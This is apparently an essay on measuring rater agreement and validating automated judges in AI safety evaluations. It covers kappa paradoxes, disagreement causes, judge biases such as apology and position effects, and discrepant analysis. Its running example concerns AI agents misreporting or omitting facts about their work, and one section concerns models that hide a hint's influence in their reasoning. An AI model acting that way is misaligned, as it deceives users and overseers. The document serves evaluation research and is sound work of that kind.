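Cohen's kappa is enough when two raters have each labelled every item. Krippendorff's alpha is better when there are many raters, missing labels or an ordered scale. Gwet's AC1 can supplement either, but it can be misleading when unsafe items are rare.

### How rare behaviour changes the numbers

The table below compares two sets of 100 items. In each set, the two raters disagree on 10 items, and each flags 5 that the other does not.

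| | Half the items unsafe | Few items unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "unsafe" | 45 | 1 |
| Both say "safe" | 45 | 89 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| **Percentage agreement** | 90% | 90% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| **Krippendorff's alpha** | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| **Agreement on "unsafe"** | 90% | 17% |
| **Agreement on "safe"** | 90% | 95% |

In the second set, each rater calls 6 items unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94², or 88.7%. The raters agree on 90%, barely more than chance, so kappa is only 0.11. In AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 11.3%, so AC1 is 0.89. Agreement on "unsafe" is the share of "unsafe" labels that the other rater also gave to the same item. The raters gave 12 such labels but both called only one item unsafe, which accounts for 2 of the 12, or 17%.

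Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a measure such as AC1 when more than 60% of items fall into one category. I think this is bad advice for safety work if AC1 is the only figure a team reports. If two raters both label 90 of 100 items safe and disagree on the other 10, they never agree that an item is unsafe. AC1 is still 0.89, while kappa is about −0.05. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar case, with a negative kappa and an AC1 close to the percentage agreement.

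Critics of kappa are right that it depends on how common unsafe items are as well as on the raters' skill. If two raters each label 95% of unsafe items and 95% of safe items correctly, with independent errors, their kappa will be about 0.81 when half the items are unsafe and about 0.40 when 4% are. But the labels are worse in the second case, because more than half of the items each rater flags as unsafe will be safe.

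A team can therefore raise its kappa without improving its raters, either by adding more unsafe items to the set or by sampling more of the transcripts that its scorer flagged. No single coefficient is enough, so the team should publish the full table of counts: 14 transcripts that both raters flagged, 474 that neither flagged, 7 that only the first flagged and 5 that only the second flagged. Readers can calculate every measure above from those four numbers.

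### Where the 0.61 pass mark comes from

Many teams want a threshold for deciding whether their labels are good enough. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide to using language models as scorers, recommends a kappa of at least 0.61 between experts. If agreement is lower, the guide tells the team to revise its rubric and try again until the experts reach that level.

That number comes from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. On their scale, a kappa above 0.80 is "almost perfect", one from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", and one from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". They recommended the scale as a useful guideline, but *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that they also acknowledged it was arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* adds that how much agreement is good enough depends on what the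 labels are for.

A fixed threshold for Cohen's kappa is also harder to reach when unsafe items are rare. If two raters each flag half of the items, they need to agree on about 80% of them to reach a kappa of 0.61. If each flags 4%, they need to agree on 97%.

Small samples make the mark even less reliable. Chrome for Developers suggests having experts label 30 to 50 samples. If two experts agree on 33 of 40 samples and each labels about half as passing, kappa is 0.65, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.89. The experts would meet the mark, though their true agreement could be anywhere from "moderate" to "almost perfect".

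The reported level of agreement can also depend on the coefficient. In the comparison of kappa and AC1, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same diagnoses of personality disorders. On the 1977 scale, the first is "moderate" and the second "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1.

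Revising the rubric until raters agree well enough is a form of tuning, so the team should measure the final agreement on transcripts it didn't use for the revisions. It should also check that the revised rubric still covers what the team set out to measure. For example, raters would probably agree more if only explicit false statements counted as misreporting, but the team would then miss agents that misled their users only by leaving something out.

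A pass mark for kappa is still useful as a warning during development. When agreement between experts falls below it, Chrome for Developers recommends grouping the samples they disagreed on and reading their reasons, which is worth doing at any kappa.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreements come from mistakes that a rater would correct if someone pointed them out, such as missing a failed test on page 40 of a transcript. The Chrome guide suggests that a team with only one expert have that person relabel a random 10% of the items a week later, without seeing the first labels. The same check works with several raters, because people seldom make the same mistake twice on the same transcript.

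If both raters stand by their labels, the rubric may be vague. For example, one may think "misreporting" includes omissions while the other doesn't. The team can fix this by rewriting the rule before the freeze.

Raters may also disagree because the transcript lacks information they need. For example, an agent might skip the slow tests and not mention it in its report. If the user had asked it to skip them in an earlier session, the report was fine, but the raters can't see that session and have to guess. Discussion won't help with this, so the team needs to supply the missing context or let raters answer "can't tell".

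Other disagreements come from differences in values. Suppose an agent writes that "nearly all" tests passed when 94% did. One rater thinks this is a normal way to talk, and another thinks a report on someone's software should be exact. Neither has made a mistake. The team can write a rule for such cases, but it would be choosing one standard over another and should say so in its report.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, counted causes like these. They asked AI safety researchers to judge research proposals and recorded them as they discussed their disagreements in pairs. A language model then sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

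| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered its prompt | 5% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They had different expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% |
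| Other | 19% |

Clearer writing or more information could largely fix the first four causes, which account for 37% of the disagreements. Another 44% came from different expectations or priorities, which are harder to resolve. These shares are rough because a model sorted the disagreements, and they may differ for safety labels.

### When disagreement is part of the answer

Most studies have too few raters to show how opinions on an item vary. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected far more labels than usual by having 123 raters in the US judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

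Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Safety experts had also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. On 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and on 4% it was the reverse. If the company had used its experts' labels, it could therefore have reported a much higher rate of unsafe conversations. The experts also wrote guidelines for raters, so they may have applied company policy more strictly than ordinary people would.

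Some of this disagreement was probably noise. A rater who answered "yes" to any of the questions about a conversation was counted as rating it unsafe. If raters made mistakes in 1% of their answers, each would rate about 15% of completely safe conversations unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from errors and poor task design. The conversations are also several years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

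The same data show why one agreement measure isn't enough for comparing groups. Latine raters agreed with one another the most on a standard measure of inter-rater reliability, but the share of raters who chose the most popular answer was highest among white raters.

The labelling form can also create or hide disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when raters have to choose one label although several seem reasonable. Suppose two raters both think that the same 30 of 100 transcripts could reasonably be labelled either "misleading" or "not misleading". If one always chooses "misleading" when in doubt and the other never does, they will disagree on all 30, even though they see those transcripts the same way. If both choose "not misleading", they will agree on all 30, and the labels will not show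 that the raters were in doubt.

The alternative is to let raters select every label they consider reasonable. The paper calls the selected labels a response set. This can change a result a lot. Suppose 4% of labels are "misleading", and raters who chose "not misleading" would also have accepted "misleading" 10% of the time. Then raters would have considered "misleading" reasonable in 13.6% of cases (4% + 0.1 × 96%).

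Guerdan and colleagues tested whether this affects the choice of a scorer. They compared eight language models on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary was fluent, using datasets with at least three human ratings per item. They used various measures of agreement with people to pick the best model, then checked how well each chosen model estimated the share of outputs with a given property. On the fluency task, the model chosen using one measure based on single-choice labels had an error 28 percentage points larger than the best model's. In an earlier version of the study, which used comments rated for toxicity, the model chosen by the usual approach performed 34% worse than the one chosen by their method.

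However, the researchers did not collect response sets from people for the main experiments. They simulated them by assuming different rates at which people would have accepted the other answer. The study therefore shows how badly the choice of a scorer can go wrong, but not how often it does in practice. Its simplest recommendation is still easy to follow: adding a "maybe" option and telling raters exactly when to use it.

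### Majority vote or the full spread

Majority voting works well against accidental errors. If three raters are each right on 90% of items and their errors are independent, the majority is right on about 97%. Majority voting also gives the yes-or-no label that most calculations need. The Chrome guide recommends reducing the votes to a majority label once the experts agree well enough.

It works badly when people disagree for good reasons. Imagine that in 10% of transcripts, 40% of users would feel misled, and that nobody would feel misled by the rest. The team could report any of these figures:

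- A majority of users would feel misled in 0% of transcripts.
- A random user reading a random transcript would feel misled 4% of the time.
- At least a quarter of users would feel misled in 10% of transcripts.

All three are true. If the team instead takes the majority vote of three random users, it will label about 35% of the contested transcripts as misleading, and which ones will depend on the users it happened to ask.

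The team should choose its rule before seeing the labels and base it on the decision the result will inform. For a reply that could lead someone to harm themselves, objections from a quarter of raters may be reason enough to act. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cut-off as a policy decision, since no statistical method can determine how many people have to object before a reply counts as unsafe.

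Whichever rule it chooses, the team should keep the individual labels, because nobody can recover them from a majority vote. Other researchers can also reuse them for new purposes. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate human answers, used the ratings from a second DICES set of 990 conversations, with an average of 72 responses per question.

Two or three labels per item are too few to measure the spread of opinion on that item, even if the team keeps them all. If one of three raters calls a transcript misleading, the share of all users who would do so could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. With 100 raters per item, the range would narrow to about ten points either way, but this would cost too much for 500 transcripts. A reasonable compromise is to have two or three people label every transcript and perhaps 20 people label a random 50 of them.

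### What discussion and filtering change

A team can try to reduce disagreement instead of reporting it. TASTE, which tests whether AI models can judge research proposals, used this approach. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten researchers, with four assigned to each prompt, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on their own and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

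Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who hadn't joined that researcher's discussion. This matters because two people who have just talked may agree only because one persuaded the other. Among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% afterwards.

Discussion alone didn't produce this increase. Across all levels of confidence, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after it, both close to chance. For judgments made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but the 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is around 12 points and the rise could be chance. Baig and colleagues found that averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%, so if the rise is real, discussion seems to have added something beyond averaging.

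The final benchmark contains only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. The researchers also limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. Most pairs combine proposals from different prompts, which often had different raters, so the estimate compares scores drawn separately for each proposal. The more usual method requires another researcher who scored both proposals. It gave an agreement of 83%, but covered only 50 of the 92 pairs.

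Filtering changed what the benchmark measures. In the original data, researchers hardly agree on which proposals are better, whereas the benchmark shows that when one researcher is confident and sees a large difference, others usually agree. The benchmark also represents fewer people, because one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, another supplied 27, and four of the ten supplied none.

Baig and colleagues report all of this, and clear cases are a sensible place to start when testing models. But the 77% doesn't measure how often safety researchers agree about proposals in general. The raters also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

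In the misreporting study, the equivalent filter would drop the 12 transcripts on which the first two raters disagreed. The remaining labels would agree perfectly, but only because the team had removed every disagreement. The measured rate would fall from 4% to 2.9%, and the scorer would not be tested on the hardest cases. The team should keep those 12 transcripts and report the results for clear and contested transcripts separately.

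### What to report

Alongside its 4%, the team should publish:

- How many raters it used, how it recruited them and what relevant background they had, such as programming experience. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for raters' demographics, so the team can attach this information to the data.
- How many raters labelled each item. Here, two people labelled all 500 transcripts and a third labelled 12.
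- The labels before adjudication, as a full table of counts, along with how the third rater settled the disagreements. The team should add that the rate would be 2.8% if both raters had to flag a transcript and 5.2% if one was enough.
- How often raters answered "can't tell", and what the rate would be if all of those transcripts counted as misreporting or if none did.
- Agreement, with an interval. The raters agreed on 97.6% of transcripts and on 70% of "misreported" labels. Kappa was 0.69, with a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.85.
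- Results for each category, such as false statements and omissions, because raters may agree well on one and badly on the other. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* likewise advises checking kappa for each category when there are several.
- Every item or rater it dropped, with the reason, who made the decision and whether that person had seen the results. If possible, the team should also give the rate with the dropped items included.

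## How should disagreement involving automated scorers be reported?

The team can compare its scorer's labels with the same scorer's labels from another run, a different scorer's labels, or the raters' labels. A paper might call any of these "agreement", but they measure different things.

| Comparison | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer with itself, on repeated runs | How much the labels vary by chance | Mistakes the scorer makes every time |
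| The scorer with another scorer | Whether the result depends on the choice of scorer | Which scorer is right, and mistakes that both make |
| The scorer with people | How often the scorer departs from human judgement, and in which direction | Mistakes that people make too, and why the scorer agreed with them |

Disagreement between two scorers puts a minimum on their errors. If they give different yes-or-no labels to a transcript, one of them must be wrong. Two scorers that disagree on 12% of transcripts therefore have error rates that add up to at least 12%, so at least one of them is wrong on 6% or more. Agreement doesn't limit how often they can be wrong, because two scorers that never flag anything agree on every transcript, including any they should have flagged.

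### The same scorer, run again

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 language-model judges choose the safer reply in each pair of chatbot replies. They then repeated the runs with the temperature at zero. One judge gave the same verdicts again, while GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of them. This happens partly because servers process requests in batches, which slightly changes the calculations and can change a close verdict.

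Most of these changes cancelled out, and no model's win rate moved by more than 0.6 percentage points. The team should therefore report both how many transcripts changed label and how much the flagged share moved.

An average can also hide where the changes occur. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly ran two small OpenAI models as judges on 29 tasks at a temperature of 1. Many tasks produced no changes, but each judge had flip rates above 20% on eight tasks. The team could similarly use reruns to find development transcripts that people should read.

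A scorer can be very consistent and still be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on general tasks. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. But when the researchers showed it each pair of responses in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, rather than the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. It also had the third-lowest agreement with the reference labels on a benchmark with objectively correct answers.

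Running a biased automated scorer five times and taking the majority label would reduce random variation but leave the bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered study of essay marking, concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

### Two scorers, one set of transcripts

A second scorer can show that a result depends on the choice of scorer. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 pieces of written reasoning from 12 models. Each piece came from a case where a model had switched its answer to a multiple-choice question to match a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's suggestion. Young counted the reasoning as faithful if it acknowledged that the hint had played a part. This matters to anyone who reads a model's reasoning to find out why it acted.

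| Classifier | Share of reasoning classified as faithful |
|---|---|
| 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| The same patterns, then a vote of three language models on cases that no pattern matched | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% |

The second classifier can't give a lower rate than the first, because it keeps every match and adds more. The second and third classifiers give different rates mostly because they differ on what counts as acknowledging the hint. Suppose a model writes that a professor suggested B, works through the problem, and says it also arrived at B. The pattern matcher counts this as faithful because the model mentioned the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to count it as unfaithful because the model didn't give the suggestion as a reason for its answer.

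For hints that encouraged sycophancy, the second classifier called the reasoning faithful in 97.3% of cases and Claude did so in 53.9%. Only the second classifier called it faithful in 883 cases, and only Claude did in 2. The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the second classifier and seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

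The 74.4% is less certain than the other two figures because the paper's breakdown by hint type implies about 82% for the pattern matcher. Young had no human labels and doesn't claim that any classifier is correct. Young recommends publishing the range, here 69.7% to 82.6%. This is better than one number, but the range isn't a confidence interval, and the rate that careful human raters would find could lie outside it.

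Judges of agent safety disagree too. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports that pairs of judges agreed on 63% to 88% of the agent transcripts they both scored. In the pair that agreed least, at least one judge must have been wrong on at least 18.5% of the transcripts, half of the 37% on which they disagreed, whatever the correct labels were.

### Agreeing with people for the wrong reason

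Comparing the scorer's labels with human labels comes closest to measuring its accuracy, but a scorer can match human labels by relying on a clue that won't always be there. For example, chatbots often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so a scorer that treated every apology as a sign of safety might agree with people quite often.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested automated safety judges on 2,303 pairs of replies to 576 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. Three people had also judged each pair. In one test, the researchers added an apology to the start of a copy of a reply and asked each automated judge which version was safer. The versions were otherwise identical, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy so often that the copy's wins exceeded its losses by 97 percentage points. Another judge, Command R, favored the original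 by 49 points.

In a second test, which was closer to normal use, the researchers added an apology to all of one model's replies and compared them with another model's. The apology changed the first model's win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the replies changed it by up to 29. Making replies longer without changing their meaning had little effect.

The judges agreed with the majority of the human raters on 62% to 71% of pairs. The judges that agreed more often weren't necessarily harder to sway. Agreement also varied by subject, with every judge below 60% on self-harm and the best reaching 78% on child sexual abuse material.

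Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then combined judges into juries that decided by majority vote. The best jury had three members, two of which favoured opposite positions, so that their biases would partly cancel out. It was much harder to sway than most single judges, but apologies and the order of replies still affected it. The researchers had chosen its members using results from the same data, so the jury might do worse on new data.

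These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may be less easily swayed. The team can check its own scorer by adding "Sorry this took a while" to the agent's final message in 50 development transcripts and counting how many labels change. No labels should change, because the apology doesn't affect whether the agent misreported its work.

The wording of the rubric can also affect verdicts. Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy in ways that three annotators certified as preserving its meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front changed verdicts up to 9.1 percentage points more often than rerunning the judge did. This baseline is important because rerunning the original prompt changed 6.8% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, while rewording it changed 7% to 9%, so most of the apparent sensitivity was random variation. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, changed no more verdicts after rewording than on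 reruns.

### When the rubric differs from what the scorer learned

A scorer may also agree with people because the rubric happens to match its training. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a typical safety policy and then removed it. Average accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the judges hadn't needed the policy.

The researchers then tried two unusual policies. One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other treated every mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a request for self-harm resources. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new policies should have changed over 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

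Misunderstanding the policies explains only part of this. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges adapted more than twice as well but still did not fully follow the new policies.

Weng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, their four main judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. However, they measured whether verdicts moved in the expected direction, while Alloula and colleagues also checked the new verdicts against the correct labels under the new policy. That check matters because a judge can become more lenient overall without applying the new policy correctly.

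A team whose rubric differs from ordinary usage should report the scorer's errors on the affected transcripts separately. For example, the rubric might count a skipped test as misreporting even when the agent said nothing false. The scorer could do well on false statements, miss most of these omissions, and still have high overall accuracy.

### One error rate for two models

A single error rate can mislead even when it is correct on average. Suppose two models both misreport in 4% of transcripts, and the scorer catches 80% of the cases from each. Its specificity is 97% on Model 1 but 93% on Model 2, perhaps because Model 2 writes longer reports with more phrases that the scorer mistakes for misreporting. It will flag these shares:

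- Model 1: 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.03 = 6.1%
- Model 2: 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.07 = 9.9%

Model 2 looks much less honest, although the two models misreport equally often.

Correcting both figures with the average specificity of 95% would widen the gap between the models from 3.8 points to 5.1. The correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends would give 1.4% for Model 1 and 6.6% for Model 2. With each model's own specificity, the same correction gives the true 4% for both.

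*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) explains that the bias in a comparison depends on how a test's errors differ between the groups, not on its pooled accuracy. Epidemiologists have known about this problem since the 1950s. Fiedler also warns that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction may not suit both equally well.

Chen and colleagues found that judges' sensitivity and specificity varied substantially with the pair of models being compared. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on replies to adversarial prompts. Their accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the reply, and many did little better than guessing.

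The team should therefore publish the scorer's sensitivity and specificity for each model it compares, along with the counts used to calculate them. With 480 honest transcripts from each model, the team could measure the four-point difference in specificity to within about 2.7 points. With 50 from each, the margin would be about 8.5 points, and the team could easily miss the difference.

A report should give the scorer's detection rate for each category of misreporting. Suppose the scorer catches 95% of false statements but only 40% of omissions. If one model's misreporting is 80% false statements and 20% omissions, the scorer will catch 84% of its cases. If another's is 20% false statements and 80% omissions, the scorer will catch only 51%, so the second model will look more honest even if both misreport equally often.

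Rare behaviour makes these breakdowns hard to estimate. If the 20 cases among the team's 500 labels are split across four categories, each has about five, and a sensitivity of 80% would mean four out of five. The team should report the counts and avoid claims about categories with so few cases. If it needs to make a claim about one of them, it can label more transcripts from that category.

### Re-checking only the disagreements

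A second look at disputed transcripts can correct human mistakes, but looking only at those inflates the scorer's results.

Suppose a scorer and the raters disagree on 50 of 500 transcripts, so they agree on 90%. A more experienced rater re-reads the 50 and overturns 20 of the human labels. Those 20 labels now match the scorer's, so agreement rises to 470 of 500, or 94%.

Nobody has re-read the other 450, where the scorer and the raters may have made the same mistake. If the experienced rater re-reads those too and overturns 18 labels, each change creates a new disagreement. Agreement falls to 452 out of 500, or 90.4%, and almost all of the improvement disappears.

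Re-checking only disagreements can never lower agreement, however poor the re-checking is. For example, if an automated scorer and the human labels disagree on 50 of 500 items, settling those 50 by coin flip would overturn about 25 labels and raise agreement from 90% to about 95%.

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, showed that the practice can substantially overestimate the sensitivity and specificity of tests for infectious diseases. Hadgu's more basic objection was that the new test helps determine who has the disease, which is a form of incorporation bias.

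The FDA's guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests advises against re-checking only the cases where two tests disagree and then revising the results. In its worked example of 220 patients, doing this raises apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, although both tests were wrong for 7 of the 211 patients on whom they had agreed. The FDA recommends publishing the original table of results and says that an unbiased estimate requires re-checking at least some of the agreements too. The re-check must also use a reference standard, because a second opinion of the same quality could be just as wrong.

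To save time, the team could re-check all 50 disagreements and a random 100 of the 450 agreements. If the experienced rater overturned 4 of those 100, the team would estimate 18 errors among the 450. But the true number could be from about 5 to 45, so the corrected agreement could be from 85% to 93%. If the claim depends on a difference that small, someone should re-check all 450 agreements.

### A specimen report

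Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card", a short summary that benchmark developers would publish about their judges. It lists the results of the rewording and policy tests along with the model version, temperature, number of reruns and date. It also combines the test results into one score, using weights that the researchers chose themselves, so the separate results are more informative.

The team should also show whether its conclusion would hold with a different scorer. Before seeing any confirmation labels, it should list every scorer that passed its development checks and that it would have been willing to use.

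Suppose the team wants to know whether the new model misreports less often than the old one. The team has 10,000 transcripts from each model, and raters have labelled a random 500 of each set. Scorer A is the frozen scorer from the earlier sections, and Scorers B and C are the alternatives named in the plan.

| | New model | Old model | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scorer A flags** | 8.0% | 11.4% | New model better by 3.4 points |
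| **Scorer B flags** | 5.0% | 6.0% | New model better by 1.0 point |
| **Scorer C flags** | 12.6% | 11.0% | New model worse by 1.6 points |
| **Raters find misreporting in** | 4.0% | 6.0% | Too close to call |

With 10,000 transcripts per model, all three differences between the scorers' figures are statistically significant, even though they don't all point the same way. A team that had used only Scorer A or only Scorer C would have published a confident answer. The results paragraph could read:

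> Raters who hadn't seen any scorer's verdicts found misreporting in 20 of 500 random transcripts from the new model (4.0%, ±1.7 points) and 30 of 500 from the old model (6.0%, ±2.1 points). The difference of 2.0 points has a margin of error of 2.7 points, so these labels don't establish that the new model misreports less often. Scorer A flagged 16 of the 20 cases from the new model and 24 of the 30 from the old one. It also wrongly flagged 24 of 480 honest transcripts from the new model (5.0%) and 33 of 470 from the old one (7.0%), which exaggerated the new model's advantage. When it was run twice more, its labels changed on 14 of the 1,000 transcripts. The analysis plan named two alternative scorers. Scorer B also gave the new model a lower misreporting rate. Scorer C gave the old model a lower rate, but it wrongly flagged 9.4% of honest transcripts from the new model and 6.0% from the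 old. The conclusion therefore depends on the scorer, and the main result is based on the raters' labels. Nobody changed a label after comparing it with a scorer's verdict.
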